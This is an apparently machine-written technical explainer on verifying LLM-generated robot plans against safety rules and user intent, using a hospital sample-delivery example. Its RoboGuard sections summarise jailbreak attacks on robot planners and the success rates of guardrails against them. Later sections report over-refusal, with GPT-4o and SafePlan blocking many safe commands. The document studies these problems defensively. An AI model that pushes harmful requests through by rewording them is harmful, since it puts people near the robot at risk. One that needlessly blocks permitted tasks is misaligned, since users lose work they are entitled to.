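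The second stage needs only the sentence and the finished formulas, so it works with any translator. It has four steps:

1. Compare the sentence with a set of reference sentences. If it is unusually different from them, defer it without translating.
2. Translate the sentence, then have a language model turn the formula back into English. A second model compares this with the original sentence and scores how far the two disagree.
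3. Translate the same sentence five times and measure what share of the formulas falls outside the largest group of equivalent ones.
4. Average the two scores, and accept the formula only if the average is no higher than a set threshold.

One rejected translation shows how the second step works. The instruction required one object to begin overlapping another at some point between times 12 and 17, and to keep overlapping it for 10 time units. The translator wrote the inner interval as `[20,30]` instead of `[0,10]`. Inner intervals are measured from the moment that satisfies the outer condition, so this would have required the overlap 20 to 30 units after that moment. The translation back into English included "between 20 and 30", and comparing this with the original instruction revealed the difference in time.

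The two scores catch different errors. On STL, 78% of translations were wrong when the repeated attempts disagreed, but 37.5% were wrong even when the attempts agreed. A model can make the same mistake in all five attempts, and the translation back into English catches some of these repeated mistakes.

The threshold comes from a calibration set of n sentences with known correct formulas. Let N(τ) be the number of wrong translations in that set that a threshold τ would accept, and let α be the risk budget. The system uses the largest τ for which

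`(N(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α`

With 200 calibration sentences and a budget of 10%, the threshold may let through 19 wrong translations, because (19 + 1)/(200 + 1) is just under 10%. The added 1s account for the next translation, which may be wrong. In the proof, each of the n + 1 sentences is held out in turn and the threshold is set from the others. At most N + 1 of the held-out translations can be both wrong and accepted, where N is the largest number of errors the budget allows. If the new sentence is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its chance of being wrong and accepted is at most (N + 1)/(n + 1), which is within the budget α.

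Wang and colleagues tested this with two translators. GPT-5.2, with twenty examples in its prompt, wrote STL and LTL, while a specially trained 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote SpaTiaL, a logic with added spatial relations. The table gives the results for a 10% budget, averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

| Logic | Complexity | All translations that were wrong | Wrong and accepted |
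|---|---|---|---|
| STL | low | 42.3% | 6.9% |
| STL | medium | 43.4% | 9.7% |
| STL | high | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| LTL | low | 64.9% | none (rejected everything) |
| LTL | medium | 50.3% | 7.7% |
| LTL | high | 50.3% | 9.8% |
| SpaTiaL | low | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| SpaTiaL | medium | 14.9% | 9.5% |
| SpaTiaL | high | 30.9% | 8.8% |

The method stayed within its error budget, but the last column gives accepted wrong formulas as a share of all sentences, including rejected ones, so it understates the error rate among accepted formulas. With the three levels of STL pooled, the system accepted only 34.7% of translations. If 10 in every 100 sentences may produce an accepted wrong formula, and about 35 are accepted, then up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong. That is better than GPT-5.2's overall error rate of 48%, but still too high to load the formulas into a robot without reading them. For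 SpaTiaL, where the system accepted 88.9%, the same calculation gives about 11%.

The guarantee also requires the new sentences to be exchangeable with the calibration sentences, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order doesn't matter. When Wang and colleagues calibrated the threshold on medium STL formulas and tested it on complex ones, the share of formulas that were wrong but accepted rose to 12.3%. Screening out unusual sentences reduced it to 7.6%. When they calibrated on complex formulas and tested on medium ones, the share was 15.1% with or without screening, because the medium sentences didn't look unusual. Clauses from a hospital's infection-control manual probably differ from the calibration set much more than these test sentences did. Even when the sentences are exchangeable, the guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets, so a particular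 set can give a threshold that lets the share exceed the allowed limit.

Some of the errors may be correct translations. The benchmark gives 114 instructions conflicting reference formulas, so a translation could be right by one reference and wrong by another. A method that uses only the sentence and the formula cannot determine which reference is correct.

The calibration set is the main obstacle to using this method for a site's own rules. A hospital might have 30 rules for its robot but need something like 200 correct translations of similar rules to calibrate the threshold. An expert could write the 30 formulas in a fraction of the time it takes to write those 200. A mistake in a standing rule is also more serious than one in a single instruction, because it affects every later plan. The method therefore seems better suited to a steady stream of user requests, which need a similar translation.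 For a fixed rule book, people can read every formula, and they could use the scores to decide which to read first.

### Missing, conflicting and vague rules

Even a perfect translation of the written rules will miss a rule that nobody wrote down. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* lists omitted constraints among the failures that can make an otherwise plausible task unsafe, and the cat in the microwave was an example. People have to look for missing rules in the risk assessment, incident reports and conversations with those who do the work now. Nurses, for example, may know not to leave samples on a sunny windowsill even if they have never seen that rule in writing.

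Conflicts between rules are easier to find by program, because a program can search in advance for a trace that satisfies every rule and report a conflict if none exists. Suppose the hospital adds the 30-minute deadline as Rule 3. A plan can satisfy all three rules on most days, but if a bed blocks the main corridor after the robot has picked up a sample, no route to the laboratory satisfies Rule 1, and waiting may break Rule 3. To find this conflict, someone has to repeat the search for situations such as a closed corridor. The search also has to require a pickup, because the rules concern only samples that the robot carries, and a robot that never leaves its dock satisfies all three.

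Finding the conflict doesn't settle it. The hospital might let the deadline slip, send a person to fetch the sample, or allow the isolation corridor for samples in sealed containers:

`G ((carrying and in_isolation_corridor) implies container_sealed)`

Each choice trades one risk against another. If nobody makes the choice beforehand, the planner will effectively make it, perhaps differently each time.

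Vague words in a rule also require choices. A rule that the robot must slow down "near" people needs a distance, and the right distance depends on how fast the robot moves and how quickly it can stop. If it travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and then needs half a metre to brake, it covers 1 metre before stopping, so a limit of 0.8 metres would be too short.

"Fragile" is harder to test because no single measurement determines it. In the design by Wickramarachchi and colleagues, a vision model can estimate such properties from an object's appearance, and the system stores each estimate with its source and a confidence score. In their example, the estimate of a screw's thread size from the camera image has a confidence of 0.70, while the thread size of the hole comes from the design files and counts as certain. The planner can then ignore facts with low confidence.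 Someone still has to set the threshold, and the paper includes no experiment to guide that choice. For blood samples, a list of tube types from the laboratory would be simpler and more reliable than estimates from camera images.

Who should make these decisions depends on where the rule came from. A hospital can tighten a limit set by law or by the manufacturer, but it can't waive one. It can change its own procedures, but the infection-control team should decide on exceptions to Rule 1 and the laboratory on exceptions to Rule 2, not a ward assistant who needs the robot in a hurry. Ståhl and Romani make the related argument that responsibility should rest with those who design, manufacture and deploy a technology, not with the workers who use it.

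The same applies when software proposes the change. Wickramarachchi and colleagues describe a system that learns from repeated cross-threading and proposes lowering the torque limit from 0.60 to 0.55 newton metres. Cross-threading happens when a screw enters its hole at an angle. A subject expert has to approve the new limit before it takes effect. This review is sensible even for a change that looks cautious, because too low a limit could leave screws loose.

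For each formula, it helps to keep the original sentence, the document and edition it came from, the definition of every term, and the name of the person or team that can change the formula. The hospital and the manufacturer can then find the formulas that need review when ISO publishes the new edition of ISO 13482 or the Commission adds its AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

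## Checking a plan against the rules

With Rule 1 written as a formula, checking Plan D takes little more work than the feasibility check did. A program already has the plan's trace. For each state, it looks up whether the robot is carrying a sample and whether it is in the isolation corridor:

| After | Robot | Carrying a sample | In the isolation corridor | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | dock | no | no | holds |
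| `go(ward3)` | Ward 3 | no | no | holds |
| `pick(blood_sample)` | Ward 3 | yes | no | holds |
| `go(isolation_corridor)` | isolation corridor | yes | yes | **broken** |
| `go(lab)` | laboratory | yes | no | holds |
| `place(blood_sample, lab)` | laboratory | no | no | holds |
| `go(dock)` | dock | no | no | holds |

The program can then report that step 3, `go(isolation_corridor)`, breaks Rule 1 because the robot is carrying `blood_sample`. The later states still make sense, so the program can also check the rest of the plan and list every violation in one report.

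Once a plan breaks an "always" rule, no later step can repair it, but a later step can still satisfy an "eventually" rule. When the robot enters the corridor, for example, the sample isn't in the laboratory, but it may still get there. A simple way to check an "eventually" rule is to work backwards from the last state. `F p` is true in a state if p is true there or if `F p` is true in the next state. Plan D's sample is in the laboratory in the last two states, so `F in_lab(blood_sample)` is true in all seven, and the plan passes Rule 2.

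### Plans with branches and loops

A plan with a loop has no single trace. Suppose someone changes Plan A so that the robot waits if a bed is blocking the main corridor:

```
go(ward3)
pick(blood_sample)
while main_corridor_blocked:
    wait
go(main_corridor)
go(lab)
place(blood_sample, lab)
go(dock)
```

The robot might never wait, or it might wait a thousand times, and each number of waits gives a different trace. A model checker handles this by turning both the plan and the rule into automata. An automaton is a set of states with arrows showing which state may follow which. In the plan's automaton, each state is a position in the program, and each test has one arrow per answer. The automaton for Rule 1 needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept" and moves permanently to "broken" if the robot is ever in the isolation corridor with a sample.

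The model checker runs the two automata together. It starts from the initial combination of position in the plan, facts about the world and state of the rule, then follows every arrow and records each new combination it reaches. It explores each combination only once, so the loop adds only a few combinations however long the robot waits. If the search reaches "broken", the path there is a counterexample, a specific run that violates the rule. If the search finishes without reaching "broken", no run of the model violates the rule.

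The waiting plan passes Rule 1 but fails Rule 2. The counterexample is a run in which nobody ever moves the bed and the robot waits forever with the sample. The plan would pass if an engineer added the assumption that someone eventually moves the bed, but the safety case would have to include that assumption. A time limit on waiting would end the loop, but the plan would then need another permitted way to get the sample to the laboratory.

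### An error that testing would rarely reveal

Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, applied this method to robot programs written by GPT-4o-mini. One task was "bring my backpack back from the lounge". The robot could move, find out where it was, check whether a person or a backpack was in the room, and ask a person for help. The rule was that it may ask only when both a person and the backpack are there:

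`G (not (person and backpack) implies not ask)`

One of the generated programs failed, and the model checker returned a counterexample in which the robot asks for help when there is no backpack in the room. The robot finds the backpack and asks someone to help. That person takes the backpack and answers "no". The robot then asks the next person without checking whether the backpack is still there.

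Testing would reveal this error only if someone playing the part of a person refused to help and walked off with the backpack while a second person was in the room. If that happened once in 1,000 errands, 100 test runs would miss it about 90% of the time. A second program passed the check, and the robot carried it out successfully.

The same group found a similar error in a program for turning right at a junction. The rule was that the robot must not drive in the step after it sees a pedestrian. The program stopped for a pedestrian but then drove on without looking again, so a second pedestrian could arrive in the meantime. In both cases, the program acted on an observation that was no longer true.

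The model checker finds these errors because of how Yang, Ward and colleagues model the surroundings. They create one state for every combination of facts the robot can sense and let any state follow any other, so in the model the backpack can vanish at any moment. This is cautious, but it can produce false alarms because the model includes changes that can't happen, such as a wall disappearing. The computation needed also grows quickly, since two facts give 4 states and 16 arrows, but ten give 1,024 states and more than a million arrows.

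### Longer plans

One way to limit this growth is to check short plans separately and then join them. Yang, Ward and colleagues offer a proof that the joined plan obeys a safety rule if each part does and the join itself doesn't break the rule. The join has to be checked because two parts can each obey a pedestrian rule but break it when combined, for example if one part ends just as the robot sees a pedestrian and the next begins by driving.

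However, the condition as stated is too weak for some rules, because it covers only the states on either side of the join. Suppose a robot that has entered an isolation room must be disinfected before it enters the kitchen. The first part of a plan visits the isolation room and ends in a corridor. The second starts in the corridor and later visits the kitchen, and neither part includes disinfection. Both parts and the join pass, but the whole plan breaks the rule. The checker can catch this by starting the second part with the rule's automaton in the state it reached at the end of the first, which records that the robot still needs disinfecting.

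Dantas and colleagues found no study that used model checking on agent plans of realistic length, which may have hundreds of actions. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing household robots, avoids the full search by sampling runs in a simulator, joining them into a tree and checking the formulas on that tree. This works even when nobody can write a full model of the robot and the house, but a pass covers only the sampled runs, so the check could miss the second request for help with the backpack. *SENTINEL* also leaves out rules with time limits, such as a 30-minute deadline for samples, because the simulators don't keep accurate time.

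Plans for software agents tend to have fewer physical facts to track. *CaMeLoT* (2026) turns such a plan, written in a restricted form of Python, into a finite-state machine and checks it before any tool runs. If the plan skips a required approval, the check produces a counterexample that the planner can use to add that step.

### Enforcing rules while the model writes

A rule's automaton can also guide the planner one step at a time. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues use GPT-4 to translate English rules into temporal logic, and experts verify the formulas. A program advances the automaton one step for each action the language model proposes. If the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, where the plan has satisfied the rules, the program blocks the action and sends the model an explanation. The model then proposes another action. For example, if the robot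 must enter the living room before the bathroom, the program blocks a direct walk to the bathroom.

They tested this on simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order of visiting rooms, and the other also covered objects:

| Method | Safe runs, room rules | Safe runs, room and object rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rules given | 38% | 30% |
| Rules in the prompt | 56% | 56% |
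| Safety Chip, unverified formulas | 84% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, verified formulas | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores are less surprising than they look, because the scoring used the same formulas that the Safety Chip enforced. They show that enforcement works if the formulas are right and the program has accurate information about the state of the house, which it read directly from the simulator. In the unverified rows, wrong formulas let violations through and also blocked good actions, so the robot completed 76% of tasks in the first set instead of 98%.

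In tests on a real robot with up to ten rules, every run with the Safety Chip was again safe. When the rules were only in the prompt, no run with more than five rules was safe. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current models would probably follow such rules more often.

*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues) uses constrained decoding to enforce the rules as the language model generates the plan. In the paper's example, the model gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, B 0.19 and D 0.04 as the next destination. The rule requires visiting B before A, so SELP rules out A, and the probabilities rise to 0.76 for B and 0.16 for D.

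SELP takes its rules from the user's command. It writes 20 paraphrases of the command, translates each one into a formula ten times, groups equivalent formulas and picks the largest group. For drone tasks, this vote raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0%. The resulting plans obeyed the command in 95.2% of drone tasks and 93.6% of robot-arm tasks, compared with 80.8% and 69.6% without constrained decoding. But a ward assistant who asks for a blood sample is unlikely to mention the isolation corridor, so SELP would need to get Rule 1 from somewhere else.

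Both systems test whether the rule's automaton can still reach an accepting state, but they don't test whether the robot can physically make the moves required. They would allow the pickup even if a bed blocked the only permitted route, so they don't replace the feasibility check.

Li and colleagues describe LogicGuard, in which a critic reviews completed runs and turns bad behaviour into new temporal-logic rules for later steps. The system removes rules that trigger too often, which should help with rules that are too broad. But a rule may also trigger often because the planner keeps making the same dangerous mistake, so a person should review each removal.

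### RoboGuard: general rules in a particular scene

The systems above need rules that name particular places or objects. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and works out what they mean in the current scene. RoboGuard was built mainly to resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a language model do something it would normally refuse.

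Before the robot starts work, an engineer gives RoboGuard the general rules and a list of the robot's actions. It then checks each plan in four steps:

1. It reads the robot's current map, which lists objects, places and the connections between them.
2. A separate language model considers each general rule in turn, explains how it applies to this map and writes a temporal-logic formula. This model never sees the user's request, so a malicious request can't influence it directly.
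3. A program joins the formulas with "and" and turns the result into an automaton.
4. The program runs the proposed plan through the automaton and accepts the plan if it ends in an accepting state.

In one example, the map shows a person, a drill and a doorway. The language model forbids going to the person and inspecting the drill. For the doorway, it explains that the robot must leave immediately so as not to block it, and writes:

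`G (goto(doorway_1) implies F (not goto(doorway_1)))`

This formula requires the robot to leave eventually, not immediately, so a plan could block the doorway for some time and still pass. The reasoning was right, but the translation was too weak, and the exact check in step 4 can't detect that.

RoboGuard's formulas refer to actions, so Rule 1 would have to say that after picking up a sample, the robot must not go to the isolation corridor until it has put the sample down:

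`G (pick(s) implies ((not goto(isolation_corridor)) W place(s)))`

Plan D would fail at step 3. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues describe the final stage as control synthesis, which is supposed to follow the user's wishes as closely as the rules allow. Their published algorithm simply returns the whole plan unchanged if the plan obeys the rules, and only the safety formulas otherwise. It wouldn't turn Plan D into Plan A by replacing the isolation corridor with the main one, so the planner would have to do that.

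### How well RoboGuard works

RoboGuard was tested with a GPT-4o planner on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit. The strongest attack used a language model to reword each request repeatedly until the planner complied. RoboGuard cut the share of these attempts that led to an unsafe plan the robot would have carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal formulas and the robot's map, the rate rose to 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all the attacks.

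Removing the reasoning in step 2 raised the success rate of attacks from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of environments. RoboGuard didn't stop the robot from completing any of the safe tasks, but there were only ten kinds of these.

An independent test was much less favourable. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 300 unsafe household instructions and five kinds of attack, also with a GPT-4o planner. In 82% of the unsafe runs, RoboGuard never intervened. The share of runs that ended in the intended harm fell from 47.7% to 23.9%. Interventions in 18% of runs can't explain the whole drop of 24 percentage points, so some of it must have another cause, perhaps random variation between runs.

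The tasks probably explain much of the difference from the original results. The original robot mostly drove around and inspected things, and its general rules covered people, privacy and hazardous areas. The household tasks included fire, electric shock and poisoning, where the danger often depends on how the robot combines ordinary objects. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, calls incomplete rules the main bottleneck for this kind of check and warns that the state the checker reads may be wrong. RoboGuard has both problems. If its map is missing a person, it writes no formula to protect them.

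### SafeGate: from hazards to a contract

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a six-stage system designed to find the hazards in a command before anyone has written a rule about them. Its hazard categories are based on the safety standards ISO 13482 and ISO 12100.

In the first stage, a language model reads the command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It looks for hazards at three levels: the task, the surroundings and the person. At each level it considers physical harm, psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences, such as leaving an object where someone could trip over it. For each hazard, it records how severe it is, whether the robot can prevent it and how certain the model is. It also lists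 important missing information.

The second stage matches each hazard to a template that people wrote in advance. A template contains the conditions that would prevent that kind of hazard, with blanks for the objects involved.

The third stage involves no language model. A program goes through these tests in order and stops at the first one that applies:

| Test | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard that the robot can't prevent | reject |
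| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | defer and ask |
| A hazard with no template | defer until someone writes one |
| Missing information that is critical | defer and ask |
| A possible critical hazard, but the model is uncertain | defer and ask |
| None of these | authorise |

Deferring a command means holding it until a person supplies what is missing. The same hazard report always leads to the same decision, so a reviewer can see which test caused it. But a language model still writes the report, and the program can't test for a hazard that the model overlooks.

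For an authorised command, the fourth stage fills in the templates to make a contract with three kinds of condition. For the hospital robot, it could contain:

- an invariant, which must be true in every state: the robot is not carrying a sample in the isolation corridor
- a guard, which must be true just before a certain action: the sample's container is sealed before the robot picks it up
- an abort condition, which must never become true: a sample is leaking

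A language model then writes a plan with these conditions in its prompt. In the fifth stage, a program computes the plan's trace, with states s₀ to s_L, and checks three things:

- every invariant is true in every state sᵢ
- if action i has a guard, the guard is true in sᵢ₋₁
- no abort condition is true in any state sᵢ

Plan D would violate the invariant in the state after step 3. If the planner can't repair its plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the command. The sixth stage tests the same contract while the robot is moving.

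All three kinds of condition apply to one state at a time, so they can't directly express Rule 2, which requires the sample to reach the laboratory later. A hospital using SafeGate would also need a temporal-logic check for that rule.

### What SafeGate's results measure

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two language models and two rule-based systems on 230 commands. Of these, 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and the rest were ambiguous. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o:

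| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | can't defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | can't defer |

SafeGate was the only system that authorised more than 90% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o on its own stopped unsafe commands just as well but held up nearly half of the safe ones. SafeGate's structure therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting more safe commands through.

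These numbers may overstate SafeGate's reliability. The group that built SafeGate also wrote the benchmark and the first set of templates, so the templates may fit these hazards better than those of a real hospital. Zero failures in 100 commands is also compatible with a true failure rate of a few percent.

The comparison with SELP and RoboGuard is not quite fair either. The benchmark tested only the first three stages, which check commands. SELP and RoboGuard were designed to constrain plans, and SELP assumes the command is acceptable. An unsafe command that they do not reject might still lead to a safe plan, and the benchmark doesn't measure that.

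SafeGate also did poorly on ambiguous commands, such as a request to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom when nobody has said what is in it. The benchmark labels asking for clarification as the right response to such commands. SafeGate asked in only 28.3% of cases and made a decision in the rest, while GPT-4o on its own asked in 91.3%. A hospital that cares most about missing information might prefer GPT-4o's caution, despite the delays.

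In another test with 30 hazardous scenarios in a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. The test included no safe scenarios, so a system that refused every command would also have blocked all 30.

The fifth stage is the most relevant to the rule check because it tests the finished plan. The only evidence for it comes from trials on a real robot, which Obi and colleagues describe without giving numbers, so we don't know how many dangerous plans it catches or how many good ones it blocks.

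### Checkers that estimate

Exact checkers need formulas, but many workplace rules exist only in English. *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system from the same group that uses a language model to judge the English directly. Its prompt contains logical rules, such as one that forbids a request if the law forbids the action in that place. Despite their logical form, these rules don't provide a formal check, because the language model decides both what the law forbids and whether the rule applies.

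On 621 requests, SafePlan reduced the share of unsafe requests that GPT-4o accepted from 74.3% to 6.3%, but it also reduced the share of safe requests accepted from 100% to 61.4%. Accepting fewer unsafe requests makes it useful as a first filter, but these rates were measured on one set of requests and don't guarantee a correct decision on the next request.

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) uses labels from a model checker to help catch a language model's mistakes. The language model first judges whether a plan obeys a rule written in English and gives its reasons. A second program turns the plan and the reasons into a list of numbers, which a small neural network maps to a point in a ten-dimensional space. The network was trained on 400 examples, each labelled by a model checker, to separate cases where the language model was right from cases where it was wrong. If a new point falls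 on the "wrong" side, RepV reverses the language model's verdict.

In one case, the language model classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". RepV reversed this and estimated a 97.1% chance that the plan obeyed the rule, and a model checker confirmed that it did. Across all tests, RepV's results matched the model checker's at least 95% of the time for the kinds of driving it was trained on, and at least 90% of the time for a robot dog and a drone.

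RepV's probability needs careful reading. The network has learned one cluster of right verdicts and one of wrong verdicts, and each has a centre. If a new point is at distance d from the nearest centre, the estimate is:

`cases within distance d that belong to that cluster ÷ all cases within distance d`

The cases come from a calibration set of 400 further examples, so the estimate assumes that new plans and rules resemble them. It also averages over everything closer to the centre of a cluster, so the clearer cases near the middle raise the estimate for a point at the edge. RepV may therefore be too confident about the cases that are hardest to judge.

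Errors also add up across rules. If RepV is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will judge a plan correctly against all five rules only about 59% of the time. RepV is also slower than an exact check, taking about 2.5 seconds per verdict, while the model checker took less than 0.1 seconds per plan. RepV's advantage is that nobody has to write a formula for each new rule.

| Checker | What it can read | What a pass means |
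|---|---|---|
| Trace evaluation | one sequence of actions and a formula | this trace obeys the formula |
| Model checker | a plan with branches and loops, a model of the surroundings and a formula | every run of the model obeys the formula |
| RepV | a plan and a rule in English | the plan probably obeys the rule, if the case resembles the calibration set |
| SafePlan | a request, scene description or plan in English | a language model found no violation |

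Even the exact guarantees are only as reliable as the formula and the model they use. *SafeInferCom*, for example, states that its guarantee does not cover mistakes in connecting words to objects, facts missing from the model, or failures of perception or movement.

A language-model judge can fail less predictably. Dantas and colleagues point out that a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when reviewing it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* adds that the judge may share the planner's weaknesses if they use the same model, similar prompts or the same information about the scene. Using a different model for the judge should help, though two models can still make the same mistake.

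Trained classifiers can perform slightly better than exact logic in practice. In the household tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 Vision and EMBGuard, reduced the rate of harm to about 20% in their best set-ups, compared with 23.9% for RoboGuard. A classifier can recognise a danger that no rule covers, which may matter more in a kitchen than applying the existing rules precisely.

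For the hospital robot, exact checks are the better choice for Rules 1 and 2, because the formulas are short and staff can test them on example plans. A language-model checker could then look for hazards that the rules don't cover. It should be able to block plans that pass the exact check, but not approve plans that fail it. Adding this checker would cause more false alarms. If it rejected harmless requests as often as SafePlan with GPT-4o does, it would stop nearly four in ten of them, and someone would have to review each one.

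## The intent check: does the plan do what was asked?

Plan E passes every check described so far, but it fetches the urine sample. To reject the plan, a program has to compare it with the request: "Take the blood sample from Ward 3 to the laboratory, then return to the dock."

The intent check compares a plan with what a person wants, while the other checks compare it with something that exists before the request arrives, such as a list of legal actions, a map or a rule book. The words of a request convey only part of what the person wants. Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues give an example in *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures*: "Can you… um please get mug, no, I mean class… on that table." The speaker phrases a request as a question and corrects it halfway through. The speech recogniser has turned "glass" into "class", and "that table" means little to a robot that can't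 tell which table the speaker means. To understand the request, the robot has to combine the words with its surroundings, the speaker's goal and its own abilities.

Sarathy and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model to handle such speech. The model either converts the speech directly into a form the robot's software can use or rewrites it in simple English for a conventional parser. Direct conversion worked better, although the simple English is easier for a person to inspect.

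### Four kinds of intent error

A plan can depart from the hospital request in four ways:

| Error | What the plan does |
|---|---|
| Omission | delivers the blood sample but never returns to the dock |
| Addition | delivers the blood sample, then fetches the urine sample as well |
| Wrong object or place | delivers the urine sample instead (Plan E) |
| Unsupported choice | takes one of two blood samples in Ward 3 without asking which |

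An unsupported choice is the hardest to detect because the plan matches the wording of the request. "The blood sample" could describe either tube, so comparing the plan with the request reveals no fault, even though the planner made a choice that only the person could make.

Additions are difficult because even good plans contain steps nobody asked for. The request doesn't mention the main corridor, but the robot has to drive through it. *Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for taking apart electric-car batteries. If an operator asks for a battery cell, the planner also removes the screws and cables that hold it in place, and the researchers rightly count this as correct.

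One way to tell necessary steps from unwanted ones is to compare the first and last states of the trace. Each changed fact should correspond to something in the request. If the robot makes a second trip for the urine sample, the sample ends up in the laboratory, and nothing in the request accounts for that change. The comparison misses unwanted steps that leave no lasting change, such as a needless detour through another ward.

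### Matching the request to the steps

The most direct method is to split the request into parts and find the steps that carry out each one. For Plan E, the result looks like this:

| Part of the request | Steps in Plan E | Match |
|---|---|---|
| take the blood sample | `pick(urine_sample)` | no |
| from Ward 3 | `go(ward3)`, before the pickup | yes |
| to the laboratory | `go(lab)`, `place(urine_sample, lab)` | right place, wrong object |
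| then return to the dock | `go(dock)`, as the last step | yes |

An empty cell in the middle column would indicate an omission. To find additions, the program also has to search the plan for steps that match no part of the request. The only one here is `go(main_corridor)`, which the robot needs to reach the laboratory.

A simple program can fill in this table if the request and the plan use the same names. If a nurse asks for "the bloods from Three", a language model has to interpret the phrase first and may get it wrong.

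Researchers use a similar comparison to score systems. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes LIMP, which turns spoken-style instructions into plans for a mobile robot with an arm. To measure how well LIMP identifies the objects in an instruction, the thesis borrows the word error rate from speech recognition:

`(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / length of the correct answer`

These correspond to wrong objects, omissions and additions. The hospital request names four things: the blood sample, Ward 3, the laboratory and the dock. Plan E gets one of them wrong, so its error rate would be 0.25. Over 150 instructions, LIMP averaged 0.07, compared with 0.22 for a planner that writes code. But calculating this score requires a correct answer someone wrote beforehand, and a robot at work has only the request.

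### Reading the task back to the user

LIMP translates each instruction into a temporal-logic formula and builds the plan from that formula. The plan should therefore satisfy the formula but, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out, a plan can satisfy a specification that misrepresents the instruction.

LIMP therefore shows the user its interpretation before it plans. For the instruction "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it", it lists the toy and the whiteboard with the question "Does this match your intention?" It then lists the subgoals in order, such as being near the toy and having picked it up, and repeats the question. If the user says no and explains the mistake, the language model writes a new formula.

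A fixed program produces these descriptions from the formula. This is safer than asking a language model to summarise the plan, because a model that has seen the request might describe Plan E as delivering the blood sample. The program would print `urine_sample`, so the user could see the mistake.

Reading the task back can still fail if the description repeats the user's own words. LIMP describes the whiteboard as the one in front of the toy, as the user did, but it works out "in front of" from the origin of its map, so it may choose a different whiteboard from the one the user means. The user might notice the mistake in LIMP's 3D display of the objects it has located, but the version in the thesis has no way to correct a misidentified object there. In the hospital, if the robot's object list had the wrong label for the tube, reading back the words "blood sample" wouldn't reveal the error,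 but a barcode scan would.

Formulas also helped less when the instruction left something unsaid. On instructions with complicated ordering, LIMP produced successful plans 65% of the time, compared with 35% for a planner that lists steps without a formula. On instructions that combined ordering with spatial descriptions, LIMP succeeded 79% of the time and the other planner 38%. But on a set that included a request from someone who likes fruit and wants "something I would like", LIMP succeeded 76% of the time and the other planner 96%. All of these systems used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models would probably score higher, but a formula still can't include a preference that the translator failed to infer.

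Erdogan and colleagues tested user approval with seven people who had never controlled a robot. Each typed one request for each of two robot arms, read the resulting list of parts to remove, and pressed "Go" if it matched what they wanted. All 14 lists matched. With so few plans, the true error rate could be as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. Because none of the plans was wrong, the test couldn't show whether these users would have noticed a wrong one.

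### Review by a language model

Instead of asking the user, a system can have a language model compare the plan with the request, as AeroEval does for drone programs. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) tested this approach on household plans. Its system first translates the task into a temporal-logic formula. A language model then reviews the plan one action at a time, using the neighbouring actions and a list of conditions taken from the formula. It can keep, move or remove the action, or insert a missing step. The system repeats the review until the plan stops changing.

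In one example, a plan for making tea pours the tea twice and never adds tea leaves. The reviewer removes the second pour and adds a tea bag.

They tested the system on plans for 71 household tasks and compared the results with reference plans. The table gives the average number of errors per plan, for plans from a model with 1 billion parameters:

| | Missing actions | Extra actions | Order errors |
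|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 10.28 | 9.14 | 16.48 |
| After review by Llama 3.2 1B | 11.18 | 9.13 | 15.12 |
| After review by Claude | 10.17 | 8.32 | 9.47 |
| After review by Claude, without the formula | 10.25 | 8.25 | 9.80 |

With Claude as the reviewer, order errors fell by 43%, but missing actions fell by only 1%. With the small model as the reviewer, missing actions increased. These are the errors an intent check most needs to find in these plans.

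The improvement in order is also hard to interpret, because Grigorev and colleagues compare the plans position by position. Suppose the reference plan is "heat water, add tea, pour, serve" and the generated plan leaves out the first step. The other three steps are in the right order, but each is one position early, so the method counts three order errors. Steps beyond the length of the reference plan also count as order errors, so removing duplicates lowers the total even if the order stays the same. A sensible plan that differs from the reference also scores badly.

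The formula made little difference. One reason may be that the system never tests the plan against the formula and only gives its conditions to the reviewer. Also, the formula for the tea example requires heating water, adding tea and serving, but does not specify their order.

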